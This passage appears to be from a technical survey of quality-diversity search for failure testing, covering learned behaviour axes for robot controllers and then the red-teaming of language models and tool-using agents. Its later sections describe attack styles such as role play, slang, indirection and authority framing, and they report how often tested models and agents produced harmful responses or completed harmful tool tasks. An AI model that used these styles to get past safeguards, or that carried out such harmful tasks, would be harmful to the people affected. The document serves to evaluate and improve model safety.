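Each wᵢ is a random direction and frequency, and each bᵢ is a random shift. Averaging over n runs gives the agent's embedding:

ψ = (1/n) × Σⱼ (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ), with the inner sum taken over the steps of run j

Each wave rises and falls across the space of states and actions, and its average shows whether the agent spent its time near the peaks or the troughs. Two agents that visit different states may have the same average on one wave by chance, but they will rarely match on all hundred waves used in the experiments.

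A hundred numbers are still too many for a grid, so the last step reduces them to four with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out. The descriptor is Aψ + c, where A projects the embedding ψ onto the top four directions, and A and c together scale each axis so that the middle 90% of the archive falls between −1 and 1. The program repeats this step five times during a search, so these axes also change.

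With such an average, the drifting and weaving cars from the earlier example have nearly identical embeddings if the state contains only the distance from the lane center. If the state also contains the sideways speed, the embeddings differ, because the weaving car spends time moving back toward the center and the drifting car never does.

A theorem in *AutoQD* bounds the chance that the distance between two embeddings differs much from the true distance. The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of runs and waves grows, but the experiments used too few runs for it to be useful. With five runs per agent, one term of the bound is 6e^(−5/8), or about 3.2, for an error of 0.75 on a distance that can't exceed about 1.4. A probability bound above 1 guarantees nothing, so the evidence for these axes is the experimental results.

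In those experiments, all the methods below used the same search algorithm to find controllers for simulated walking and swimming robots. The table gives QD-scores in units of 10,000, averaged over three searches and measured on a map with the hand-made axes. For five of the six robots, those axes were the share of time each foot touched the ground. One version of AURORA compressed only the last state of a run, and the other compressed every tenth state.

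| Robot | *AutoQD* | Hand-made axes | AURORA, last state | AURORA, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.43 | 182.58 | 5.57 | 19.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.78 | 24.91 | 11.35 | 11.38 |
| Hopper | 1.84 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| Swimmer | 21.31 | 11.09 | 8.05 | 10.26 |
| Walker2d | 18.36 | 11.39 | 7.71 | 12.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.09 | 1.81 | 3.00 | 3.36 |

The search that used *AutoQD*'s axes scored higher on the hand-made map than the search that used the hand-made axes. Garrabé and colleagues found a similar result in their grasping experiment.

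In failure testing the agent stays the same, so the one-to-one link between agents and occupancy measures no longer helps. The distance between occupancy measures is still useful because it is large when two scenarios lead the agent through different states and actions.

### Choosing which variation counts

A second measure in the *AutoQD* experiments estimates the number of distinct behaviors in a collection from how similar its members are. For Walker2d, the estimate was 10.2 with the hand-made axes and 8.4 with *AutoQD*, although the measure uses the same type of wave averages as *AutoQD*'s axes. *AutoQD*'s axes captured variation in the lowest joints, and the search missed gaits that lift the legs fully. For HalfCheetah, the search collected many slow ways of sliding along the ground.

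PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, which may have little to do with the tester's question. *AutoQD* gives better controllers more weight in the PCA, and a tester could weight runs by severity in the same way, so that the axes describe differences among severe runs. The benefit is uncertain. On Walker2d, a comparison of eight searches with the weights and eight without found no significant difference.

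The relevance-guided variant of AURORA, RUDA, takes its guidance from a task. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, regularly let a program solve a task with the controllers in the archive and kept a list of up to 200 that it had used. They then stretched distances near those controllers:

distance(i, j) = rᵢ × ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

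where rᵢ is 1 divided by the average distance from run i to its 15 nearest neighbors on the list. Suppose a new run is 0.5 away from its closest neighbor in the archive, and the archive requires a distance of 1. If the run's average distance to the list is 0.25, then r is 4, the stretched distance is 2, and the run enters. If the average is 2, then r is 0.5, the stretched distance is 0.25, and the run enters only by beating its neighbor.

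Grillotti and Cully tried this on a six-legged robot with three tasks. In navigation, RUDA needed fewer moves than AURORA to reach a goal, but a hand-made axis for the final position did best. When the task was to move forward quickly, RUDA's archive covered fewer gaits overall than AURORA's, but more of those that moved the robot at least 1.4 meters in three seconds. A tester could put known failures on the list, and the archive would then keep finer distinctions around them. The risk is that the search would concentrate on the kinds of failure it happened to find first.

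Testers can also learn the axes from human judgments of similarity, as Ding and colleagues (2024) do in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. A tester could show an engineer replays of the three cars, ask whether the drifting car is more like the swerving one or the weaving one, and adjust the axes until distances along them agree with many such answers. Unlike the raters in the DeepHyperion procedure, the engineer would not have to name a feature. But the answers can only reflect differences visible in a replay.

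### Embeddings from a network trained elsewhere

Using a network already trained on other data avoids retraining. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, describe behavior with CLIP, a vision model that turns a picture into 512 numbers, which are similar for pictures that show similar things. Their method, GAME, takes five evenly spaced frames from the video of a run and joins their CLIP outputs into a descriptor of 2,560 numbers. Because CLIP does not change, a video gets the same descriptor in every search.

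They applied it to a simulated battle between two armies of 160 units. One side evolved strategies against 100 fixed opponents, and then the sides switched. This is closer to testing than a search for good walking robots is, since each strong counter-strategy exposes a weakness in a fixed opponent. For comparison, they used two hand-made axes, the evolving side's average remaining health and the length of the battle.

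Across three repetitions, the video descriptor led to more varied battles, and the amount of variety was more consistent. However, Anne and colleagues measured variety on a two-dimensional projection of the video descriptor itself. This favors the search that used the descriptor, and the projection captures only about a third of the descriptor's variation. The hand-made axes produced some very strong strategies, and Anne and colleagues suggest this is because these axes follow the score closely and so concentrate the search on better play.

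A video descriptor measures visual differences between tests, so changing the color of the floor may move a test farther on the map than changing the reason it failed. The descriptor may also miss a collision that happens between two of the five frames.

Behavioral foundation models also have a learned space, but Bendib and colleagues use it for searching rather than for the archive's axes. Such a model trains once on recorded behavior and can then produce many different behaviors, each from its own list of 50 numbers. The researchers search over those lists instead of the thousands of weights in a neural network, and their archive keeps ordinary descriptors on a 50-by-50 grid. The method found good behaviors in difficult tasks where searches over network weights found almost none. This result supports using a learned search space but doesn't bear on learned axes. The equivalent for a tester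 would be a program that generates realistic scenarios from a few numbers.

### Q-DEG: learned axes in a search for failures

Q-DEG applies learned axes directly to failures. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, such as picking up the bowl next to the plate. They ran the models, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on ten simulated tasks. The models completed more than 96% of attempts when the tasks were in their usual form.

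A scene has 25 settings, which cover the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colors of the table background and of reflections. The search works as follows:

1. The optimizer CMA-ES proposes eight scenes.
2. A repair program moves the objects as little as possible until the instruction fits the scene again, for example by bringing the bowl back next to the plate.
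3. The robot attempts each scene four times. The severity is the share of attempts that fail, except that a scene with four failures scores 0.
4. The program reads the activations, the internal values of the model's last layer before it chooses an action, at the start of each attempt. It averages them over the four attempts. Depending on the model, this gives 1,024 to 4,096 numbers.
5. PCA reduces the activations to two numbers, which determine the scene's cell on a 100-by-100 grid. The researchers fitted the PCA beforehand to 32 random scenes for each task and didn't refit it.
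6. CMA-ES receives a score for each scene, the severity minus a threshold for its cell and minus a penalty for repairs. The threshold starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way toward each higher severity found there. In an empty cell, an unrepaired scene with a severity of 0.75 scores 0.75, and an equally severe second scene in the same cell scores 0.675.

When no new scene improves on its threshold, the search restarts from the most severe scene in a randomly chosen occupied cell.

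Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random scenes near the standard ones and with CMA-ES searching only for failures. Each method had 3,200 attempts, four per scene, so its 800 scenes could fill at most 8% of a 100-by-100 map. The researchers counted the scenes that failed in some but not all attempts, and they used DINOv2, another vision model, to measure how much the scenes differed in appearance. They did not judge the results by the share of cells filled.

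Q-DEG's scenes looked more varied than those from CMA-ES or uniform sampling for all three robot models. CMA-ES found about as many failing scenes for two of the models, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. For π0.5, the hardest model to break, Q-DEG found more failing scenes than CMA-ES. Sampling settings uniformly across their whole range worked badly, yielding 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5, because the robots failed most of these scenes every time.

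The researchers then retrained each model on its own successful attempts in the scenes that each method had found. The table gives the average success rate over four test sets: the standard tasks and the scenes held back from each of the three searches.

| Robot model | Before retraining | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.17% | 49.44% | 45.52% | 56.07% |
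| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.35% | 70.10% | 64.83% | 79.21% |
| π0.5 | 67.20% | 68.70% | 79.14% | 80.88% |

π0.5 improved from 38.03% to 81.81% on Q-DEG's own held-out scenes, but π0-FAST improved only from 54.83% to 56.13%. Retraining lowered success on the standard tasks, most for π0-FAST, which dropped from 96.80% to 89.60%. In two bowl-grasping tasks on a real robot arm, the model retrained on Q-DEG's scenes reached for the right bowl more consistently than the others.

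Neither alternative used a map, and Zhao and colleagues did not try a map with hand-made axes such as camera height and distance between objects. The results therefore favor searching for varied failures over searching only for severe ones, but they don't show that activations make better axes than measures a person would choose.

### What Q-DEG's axes merge and hide

Q-DEG's axes describe the model's activations in response to a scene before the arm has moved. If two scenes produce similar activations, they share a cell, even if the arm drops the bowl in one and reaches for the wrong bowl in the other. Only an axis computed later in the run could separate these failures.

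A tester can find a scene's cell from a single step and, as with an input axis, skip the four full attempts if that cell already has enough tests. But the cell can change when the model does, as with an outcome axis, so the tester has to rerun the saved scenes after retraining.

Activations can also reflect the model's confusions. If a driving program mistakes a repaired strip of asphalt for a lane line, its activations for the two may be almost the same, which would put the failure in the same cell as ordinary roads. In the digit-reading experiments by Zohdinasab and colleagues, axes from a poorly trained network mixed failures with passes far more than axes from a well-trained one.

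The PCA also discards information. Its two axes captured about half of the variation in activations among random scenes close to the standard ones. The search moves to scenes further from the standard ones, where the discarded directions may matter more.

The scoring rule gives a severity of 0 both to scenes that always fail and to scenes that never fail, so the map shows the worst failures as if they were safe. Zhao and colleagues excluded scenes that always fail because they needed successful attempts for retraining, and because such scenes may be impossible for any robot.

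The rule also lowers the average scores of other severe scenes. If a scene fails with probability p in each of four independent attempts, its average severity is p − p⁴, because the rule changes a score of 1 to 0 when all four attempts fail. This average is highest when p is about 0.63. A scene that fails 90% of the time averages 0.244, about the same as one that fails 25% of the time (0.246). A tester who wants a list of failures should save the number of failed attempts with each scene and check separately whether the scenes that always fail are possible.

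### Making learned axes usable

A learned axis has no name, so testers can't tell from its value what went wrong. They can look for its meaning by correlating it with measures they already understand, such as speed, brightness or time to failure. They can also replay a few runs from each end of the axis. If the axis follows the background color, they can remove the color from the recordings and train again.

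Axes learned from failures alone would describe how failures differ from each other instead of how they differ from passing runs. An autoencoder needs many examples, so with a few dozen failures PCA is the safer choice. PCA has few settings, and when the recorded quantities are named, it shows how much each one contributes to an axis.

When people can name the differences that matter, hand-made axes are easier to read and stay the same from one search to the next. Learned axes are most useful when the recordings are images or internal values, or when the tester suspects that the obvious measures miss something. The tester can then use both, guiding the search with learned axes and placing the saved runs on a fixed hand-made map for the report. Failures that share a cell on that map but lie far apart on the learned axes are worth replaying, because they may have different causes.

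## Sorting the failures of language-model agents into categories

When an agent reads and writes text, most testers use named axes instead of learned ones. They write a list of categories, such as kinds of harm, and a language model assigns each test to one of them. The resulting map is easy to read, but every cell depends on how the model labels the tests.

Most of the tests are prompts, the texts a user gives to a language model. Red teaming is the deliberate search for prompts that lead to harmful responses.

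### From a category list to a cell

Filing a test by category takes four steps:

1. The tester writes a list of categories for each axis and defines each one in a sentence.
2. A labeling model reads the definitions and the test and returns one category. On an axis with a scale, it returns a score, such as a number from 0 to 1.
3. Several people label a sample of the same tests without seeing the model's answers, and the tester compares the two sets of labels.
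4. The program files the test in the cell that its labels point to.

Red-teaming researchers have mostly applied step 3 to severity, meaning whether a response is harmful, and skipped it for the axes.

### Rainbow Teaming: the label comes first

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to prompts. One axis held ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other ten attack styles, such as slang or role play, which gave 100 cells. Both axes describe the prompt, so they are input axes.

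Their program skipped step 2. It picked a cell, instructed a language model to write a prompt for it, and assigned the prompt to that cell without checking the fit. They gave three reasons: a classifier might label prompts wrongly, a model choosing for itself might neglect whole categories, and choosing the cell first lets the search avoid cells that already hold effective prompts. Another model then compared the responses to the new prompt and the elite, and the program kept whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

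The method filled its map with failures of the models tested. GPT-4 classified about 92 of the 100 prompts as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98 against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan reports that testers also used the method to evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

A prompt filed under "fraud" and "slang" may contain neither. The results include an indirect check of the risk category but no check of the style. Llama Guard, a classifier trained to flag unsafe text, counted a prompt as successful only if the response broke the rule for the prompt's own category. It counted 95% of the prompts against Llama 2 7B as successful, while GPT-4, which accepted any kind of harm, counted 92%. Most prompts therefore seem to have produced the kind of harm they were filed under, though Llama Guard also flags more responses than people do.

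Some text axes need no judgment. In a second application, Samvelyan and colleagues searched for factual questions that a model answers wrongly. They sorted the questions into 400 cells by topic, length in characters and question word (who, what, when or where). A program can count characters and look for a question word without error, so only the topic could be misclassified.

### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming: models assign the labels

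Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, assign the labels after writing the prompt. They criticize earlier searches for measuring diversity by word overlap or by sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Two prompts can differ on both measures and still use the same style to elicit the same kind of harm. Wang and colleagues instead define a test's behavior as a pair (c, s), where c is the risk category and s is the attack style.

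Llama Guard 3 takes the prompt and the response and assigns a probability to each of 14 risk categories. The most probable category becomes c, and the classifier's probability that the response is unsafe serves as the severity. A general-purpose language model picks one of 11 styles from the prompt alone, so the style, unlike the risk category, doesn't depend on what the tested model did.

QDRT trains several models to write prompts and rewards them when the labeling models recognize the requested category and style. The table shows coverage of the 154 cells when GPT-4.1 labels the styles.

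| Source of the prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test sets | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| GFlowNets, which seek varied embeddings | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The Rainbow Teaming row suggests that labels given in advance can overstate variety. Rainbow Teaming aims prompts at every cell of its grid, but the prompts filled only about half of the cells when other models assigned the labels. Some of the shortfall may come from the tested models, because their responses affect the risk category.

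Part of QDRT's lead comes from being scored with the same labels that guided its training. To test this, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model not used in training, reassign all the styles. They kept the prompts and severities fixed and recomputed the QD-scores. QDRT's score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on Llama, from 93.9 to 91.9 on Gemma and from 130.2 to 117.4 on Qwen2.5, but it stayed ahead of the other trained generators on all three.

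This shows that the ranking of the methods does not depend on one labeling model, but it gives little information about how often the two models agreed. If the new model swapped the "slang" and "misspelled" labels on every prompt, the QD-score would not change. The share of prompts that kept their label would measure this agreement directly. Wang and colleagues leave testing the style labels against human judgment to future work.

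### How far model labels agree with people

The closest measurement comes from Samvelyan and colleagues. Four of them marked 100 responses as safe or unsafe, and they compared their marks with those of the two models. Because most of the responses were unsafe, two labelers who guessed would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the two labelers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same rate of "unsafe" marks but assigned them at random. People marked 70% of the responses unsafe and GPT-4 marked 66%, so p_e is 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.56. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

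| Labelers | Observed agreement | Expected by luck | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 83% | 58% | 0.60 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 81% | 56% | 0.56 |
| A person and Llama Guard | 78% | 61% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 and Llama Guard | 79% | 59% | 0.49 |

GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, which is the usual argument for using a model in place of human labelers. But all the labelers were answering a yes/no question about severity, and the result doesn't carry over to choosing among 11 styles. Errors on the two axes also compound. If a model chose the right risk category 85% of the time and the right style 80% of the time, independently, only 68% of tests would be in the right cell.

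Wrong labels tend to raise coverage, because a single test is enough to fill a cell. Suppose a search produces 5,000 prompts, none of them in slang, and the labeling model wrongly marks 1% of them as slang. Those 50 prompts would probably fill all or nearly all of the 14 slang cells. The entire slang row of the map would then be false, even with an overall labeling accuracy of 99%.

Testers should have people check the elites, including some from every row and column, as well as a random sample of all tests. A random sample mostly contains common categories, while the errors that create false cells are concentrated in rare ones.

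### Overlapping categories and catch-alls

A test can have only one value on each axis, but a single prompt can easily combine several styles. For example, a prompt written in dialect, full of spelling mistakes, by someone posing as an official fits three of the 11 styles. The labeling model has to return one of the three, and small changes to its instructions may change the result. Wang and colleagues gave their smaller labeling model only the names of the styles but gave GPT-4.1 a one-sentence definition of each, so the two models could easily have labeled the same prompt differently.

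Testers can measure this before a search by labeling a few hundred prompts several times, with the categories reordered or the definitions reworded. If the labeling model gives a probability for each category, testers can also record the second most likely one. Two styles that often rank first and second for the same prompt overlap too much, and testers should merge them or add a rule about which takes priority.

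Categories can also differ in breadth. Llama Guard 3 has one category for non-violent crimes, which includes fraud, drugs, illegal firearms and hacking. Rainbow Teaming gives each of the four its own category. Four failures in the same style, one of each kind, would fill four cells on a Rainbow Teaming map but only one on a QDRT map, where three of them would be discarded. However, only the QDRT list has categories for defamation and false information about elections.

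Wang and colleagues added a "straightforward request" style, for prompts that hide nothing, to the ten styles from Rainbow Teaming. Without it, the labeling model would have to label plain requests as one of the disguises. The list still has no category for disguises that nobody thought of. An "other" category would collect these, but unrelated failures would then compete for the same cell. A tester who adds one should keep all the tests that land there and read them regularly. When several are similar, they can become a new category.

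### Scores in place of labels: *Manifold of Failure*

Testers can score prompts on a scale instead of sorting them into categories, which allows for prompts that are only partly indirect. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5-Mini to score every prompt from 0 to 1 on two axes. Query indirection runs from a direct request to a metaphor or an invented situation, and authority framing runs from no claim of authority to the voice of an administrator or expert. Each axis has 25 intervals, so the map has 625 cells. Each search used 15,000 queries.

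Two other models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score each response on ten kinds of harm. The severity is the highest of the ten scores, and a cell counts as a failure if the severity is above 0.5.

| Tested model | Filled cells | Coverage | Cells with a failure | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63.0% | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36.3% | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72.3% | 0 | 0.47 |

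Llama-3-8B failed almost everywhere on its map, except in a few narrow bands at particular levels of authority. GPT-OSS-20B's failures clustered among direct prompts with little or moderate authority and along the edge where authority was highest, with safe cells scattered between them. GPT-5-Mini had no failing cells. An engineer could use GPT-OSS-20B's map to look for specific weaknesses, whereas Llama-3-8B's map suggests that its safety training is weak overall.

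The empty cells are harder to interpret. Both axes describe only the prompt, so a prompt belongs in the same cell whichever model receives it. Any cell that one search filled could therefore be filled for the other models too. PAIR, an earlier red-teaming method, covered 63.2% of the same grid on GPT-OSS-20B but found only 73 failing cells. The blank areas of the GPT-OSS-20B map therefore result from how the search worked. One cause may be a setting that Munshi and colleagues list as a severity threshold of 0.05 for empty cells. If it excludes tests that score below that value, prompts that drew entirely harmless responses were not recorded, and safe regions look unexplored.

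The narrow bands, which Munshi and colleagues interpret as thresholds at which a model recognizes authority, may also come from the scoring. Models often give round numbers when asked for a score. Each interval is 0.04 wide, so scores in steps of 0.05 would never fall in the intervals that start at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. The bands on the Llama-3-8B map lie near 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, next to three of these gaps, and similar bands appear on the other two maps, which used the same scorer. Round scores can't be the whole explanation, because they could reach only 441 cells and GPT-5-Mini's map has 452 filled cells. A histogram of the raw scores would show how many are multiples of 0.05.

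GPT-5-Mini's severity, which never went above 0.50, is open to a similar doubt. Munshi and colleagues attribute this hard limit to stronger safety training. However, their settings appear to give equal weight to the judges' votes and the probabilities they report. If both judges vote "safe", the votes add nothing and the score can't exceed 0.50. A mean of 0.47 would then require an average reported probability of about 0.94, which makes sense if the judges were reporting how sure they were of their verdict. In that case, the shading on this map would show confidence that the responses were harmless, though the finding that no cell failed would stand.

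Munshi and colleagues say that people should validate the severity judges, but they report no check of the axis scores. GPT-5-Mini assigned those scores, wrote new prompts and was one of the tested models, so its judgments of what sounds authoritative shaped all three maps.

### Different wording, same failure

GPT-5-Mini's map contains 452 prompts that differ in indirection and authority, and the model responded safely to all of them. A model that fails on 90 differently worded prompts may have one weakness or many.

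*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Q-DIG, a method that searches for phrasings of an instruction that make a robot arm fail at a task it can normally do. Q-DIG sorts the phrasings along a single axis with eight categories, including slang, uncommon vocabulary, needless adverbs and long-winded phrasing. Five of the categories came from an earlier study, and the researchers added three after looking at instructions that had caused failures. A later method from an overlapping group, Q-DEG (Zhao and colleagues), uses the robot model's internal activations instead of named categories.

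GPT-4o wrote instructions in a requested style and then, in a separate step, labeled the style of each one. An instruction's severity is p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate, so severity is highest when the robot succeeds half the time. An instruction on which the robot always fails scores 0, because it may no longer describe the task.

On a set of ten simulated tasks, Q-DIG filled 97% of the eight categories. Plain rephrasings by the same language model filled 36%, or about three categories, although their wording was slightly more varied than that of Q-DIG's instructions on a measure of word overlap (0.963 against 0.947). Varied wording therefore does not ensure that instructions cover many categories. But GPT-4o used the same category list to write the instructions and to label them, so it could misunderstand a category the same way both times. Forty people judged how natural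 the instructions sounded, but none checked the categories.

The categories also overlap. For example, an instruction to push a drinks can "carefully", phrased like a technical manual, has a needless adverb, uncommon words and long-winded phrasing. The categories don't describe what the robot does, and it may miss the can in the same way under all eight.

Dropping the list and grouping prompts by similarity doesn't solve the problem, as Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, found. They grouped the same 3,139 prompts with two measures of difference. One compares embeddings:

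d(p, q) = (1 − cosine similarity of p and q) / 2

The other uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another:

d(p, q) = 1 − (P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)) / 2

With the same cutoff, the embeddings gave groups that mostly kept to one topic, while the implication measure gave a few large groups that mixed topics. The grouping method added to the mixing because it joins any two prompts linked by a chain of close neighbors, even if the two have little in common. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of groups is not evidence of diversity. They also point out that differently worded prompts can be equivalent, and that nearly identical ones can ask for opposite things.

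### Labels for what the agent did

An agent that uses tools leaves a record that is easier to classify than its text. *T-MAP* (2026) tested an agent, built on GPT-5-mini, that could run code, browse the web, manage files, and send email and chat messages. Its map has eight risk categories and eight attack styles, and as in Rainbow Teaming, the program chooses the cell before writing the prompt. The severity has four levels:

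- Refused: the agent made no tool calls.
- Error: it made tool calls, but they raised an error.
- Weak success: it completed part of the harmful task.
- Realized: it completed the whole task.

A log is enough to identify the first two levels. A model has to judge only whether the harm was partial or complete, so people would have far fewer labels to check than if the model judged harmfulness freely.

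The researchers also counted how many different sequences of tool calls led to complete harm and averaged the counts over the five tool environments. The table compares *T-MAP* with the other methods they ran.

| Method | Share of cells with realized harm | Different tool sequences | Average similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.9% | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| Repeated fresh prompts | 10.0% | 6.0 | 0.52 |
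| Refining each cell separately | 15.6% | 9.2 | 0.52 |
| Search in the manner of Rainbow Teaming | 32.5% | 12.8 | 0.52 |
| *T-MAP* | 57.8% | 21.8 | 0.47 |

Prompt similarity hardly differs between the methods, but the number of tool sequences varies by a factor of 18. *T-MAP* also notes that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity. In its own results, about 37 of the 64 cells (57.8%) had realized harm, but these cells contained only about 22 different tool sequences, so about 15 repeated a sequence already found in another cell.

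Sorting by tool sequence can also merge distinct failures. An agent that looks up a contact and sends an email makes the same two calls whether the message is a scam or a threat. A map with the tool sequence on one axis and the kind of harm on the other would separate the two but still put ten rewordings of one scam in the same cell.

Tool sequences become too numerous for an axis when runs are long. A tester can then classify each action and count. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, did this for a language-model agent that collects objects in a simulated house and carries them to a goal. They used two axes:

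interaction intensity = information-gathering actions / all actions

goal-directedness = advancing actions / (advancing + backtracking + repeated low-value actions)

An advancing action moves the task to its next milestone. A tiny constant in the second denominator prevents division by zero. If an agent takes 200 actions, of which 50 gather information, 30 advance the task, 10 backtrack and 20 needlessly repeat earlier actions, its interaction intensity is 0.25 and its goal-directedness is 0.5.

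The 10-by-10 archive holds planning instructions that work well. When the agent makes no progress for ten steps, the program returns it to the last milestone and switches to the untried instructions farthest away in the archive. With GPT-4, the agent averaged 0.47 on the benchmark's measure of task success, compared with 0.31 without switching and 0.41 when the program switched but ignored the axes. The gap between 0.41 and 0.47 is modest evidence that distance on the axes reflects a useful difference in behavior.

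Xu and colleagues conclude by calling for axes based on task outcomes rather than "prompt statistics alone". Their own axes are already a step in that direction, since they count actions in the run. But goal-directedness would need to change to be useful for sorting failures, because its formula counts backtracking and repetition equally. An agent that walks back and forth between two rooms can have the same score as one that keeps trying the same locked door. A tester could give each behavior its own axis, or label every failed run by whichever of the two was more common.

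## Setting the number of axes and the size of the cells

Xu and colleagues divided each of their two axes into ten intervals, so their archive had 100 cells. With 50 intervals per axis, it would have had 2,500 cells, and the same runs could have counted as many more kinds of behavior. Testers set the size of the cells on a numerical axis by choosing the number of intervals, and on a categorical axis by choosing how broadly to word each category.

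### How the count depends on the cells

Suppose a map has two axes that run from 0 to 1, and the agent fails everywhere inside one rectangle, 0.3 wide and 0.2 high, and nowhere else. The rectangle covers 3 × 2 = 6 cells if each axis has 10 intervals, and 15 × 10 = 150 cells if each has 50. A search that finds a failure in every one of these cells would report 6 distinct failures on the first grid and 150 on the second, although the agent's weakness is the same. If the edges of the rectangle don't line up with the grid, it can touch up to 12 cells on the first and 176 on the second.

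Adding an axis also multiplies the number of cells. If a two-axis grid has 150 cells and the tester adds a third axis, unrelated to the failure and cut into 50 intervals, the grid grows to 7,500 cells.

Three faults that each occur only in a spot much smaller than a cell would fill about three cells at either 10 or 50 intervals. Comparing counts at two resolutions therefore helps distinguish separate spots like these from a broad region of failure, where the count climbs steeply as the cells shrink.

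Cell size can also reverse a comparison between two testing tools. In this invented example, tool A finds 300 failures scattered over a small 0.1 by 0.1 square, and tool B finds 60 over the whole map. The table gives the average number of cells each tool would fill.

| Intervals per axis | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 45 |
| 50 | 25 | 59 |
| 100 | 95 | 60 |

On the coarse grid tool B looks 45 times better, and on the finest grid it looks worse.

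### How many cells a test budget can fill

If a test is equally likely to land in any of N cells, it misses a particular cell with probability 1 − 1/N. All n tests miss that cell with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, so the expected number of filled cells is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

The table applies the formula to 5,000 tests, the budget that Mazouni and colleagues used with a 50-by-50 grid.

| Grid | Cells | Tests per cell | Expected filled cells |
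|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 2 | about 2,160 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | about 3,930 |
| 50 × 50 × 50 | 125,000 | 0.04 | about 4,900 |
| 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 | 6,250,000 | 0.0008 | about 4,998 |

With four axes, only about two of the 5,000 tests would land in a cell that another test already occupies. The number of distinct failures is then almost the same as the number of failing tests, and severity hardly affects which tests the archive keeps, because so few tests share a cell.

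Real tests cluster in part of the map, so random testing fills fewer cells than the formula predicts. A search can fill more because it targets empty cells.

The number of tests per cell varies enormously between studies.

| Search | Tests | Cells | Tests per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouret and Clune, small neural networks | 20 million | 262,144 | 76 |
| Munshi and colleagues, harmful prompts | 15,000 | 625 | 24 |
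| Fontaine and Nikolaidis, joystick-controlled arm | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Mazouni and colleagues, three agents | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, robot models | 800 | 10,000 | 0.08 |

The search described at the top could use a fine grid because it ran about 4,000 times as many tests as Mazouni and colleagues did. A tester who uses the same grid with far fewer tests gets an archive in which few tests are ever compared with another in the same cell.

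### What the cell size does to the search

When cells are large, the small changes that MAP-Elites makes to its elites rarely move a test into a different cell. If the changed test is no more severe than the elite already in its cell, MAP-Elites discards it, even if further changes to it would have led to a new region of the map. Researchers call such intermediate tests stepping stones.

When cells are very small, the search keeps nearly every test and no longer favors severe ones. Suppose a search starts with 1,000 random tests, continues to 5,000, and never discards any. It makes each new test by changing a copy of one chosen at random from all those found so far. Each initial test then produces, on average, only about 1.6 changed copies over the whole search, whether it nearly failed or passed safely.

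Experiments outside failure testing show both effects. In *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021), Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with CMA-ME, which uses the optimizer CMA-ES to look for candidates that improve the archive. They used a benchmark formula that sends most random candidates to the center of the map. The two methods performed similarly on a 100-by-100 grid, and CMA-ME did better on a 500-by-500 grid. They explain that the coarser cells made it hard for either method to move through the map.

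*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) covers 25 resolutions. CMA-ME did worse as cells became coarser, while MAP-Elites did worse as they became finer, because it had more elites to choose parents from. The new method, CMA-MAE, performed about the same at every resolution. Like Q-DEG, it scores each candidate against a threshold that rises slowly in each cell. But it needs a different setting for each grid. If the threshold moves a share α₁ of the way toward each better score on one grid, then on a grid with r times as many cells the share should be

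α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)ʳ

For example, increasing the grid from 100 by 100 to 200 by 200 cells makes r equal to 4 and raises a share from 0.01 to 0.039. Each smaller cell receives fewer candidates, so its threshold has to rise faster.

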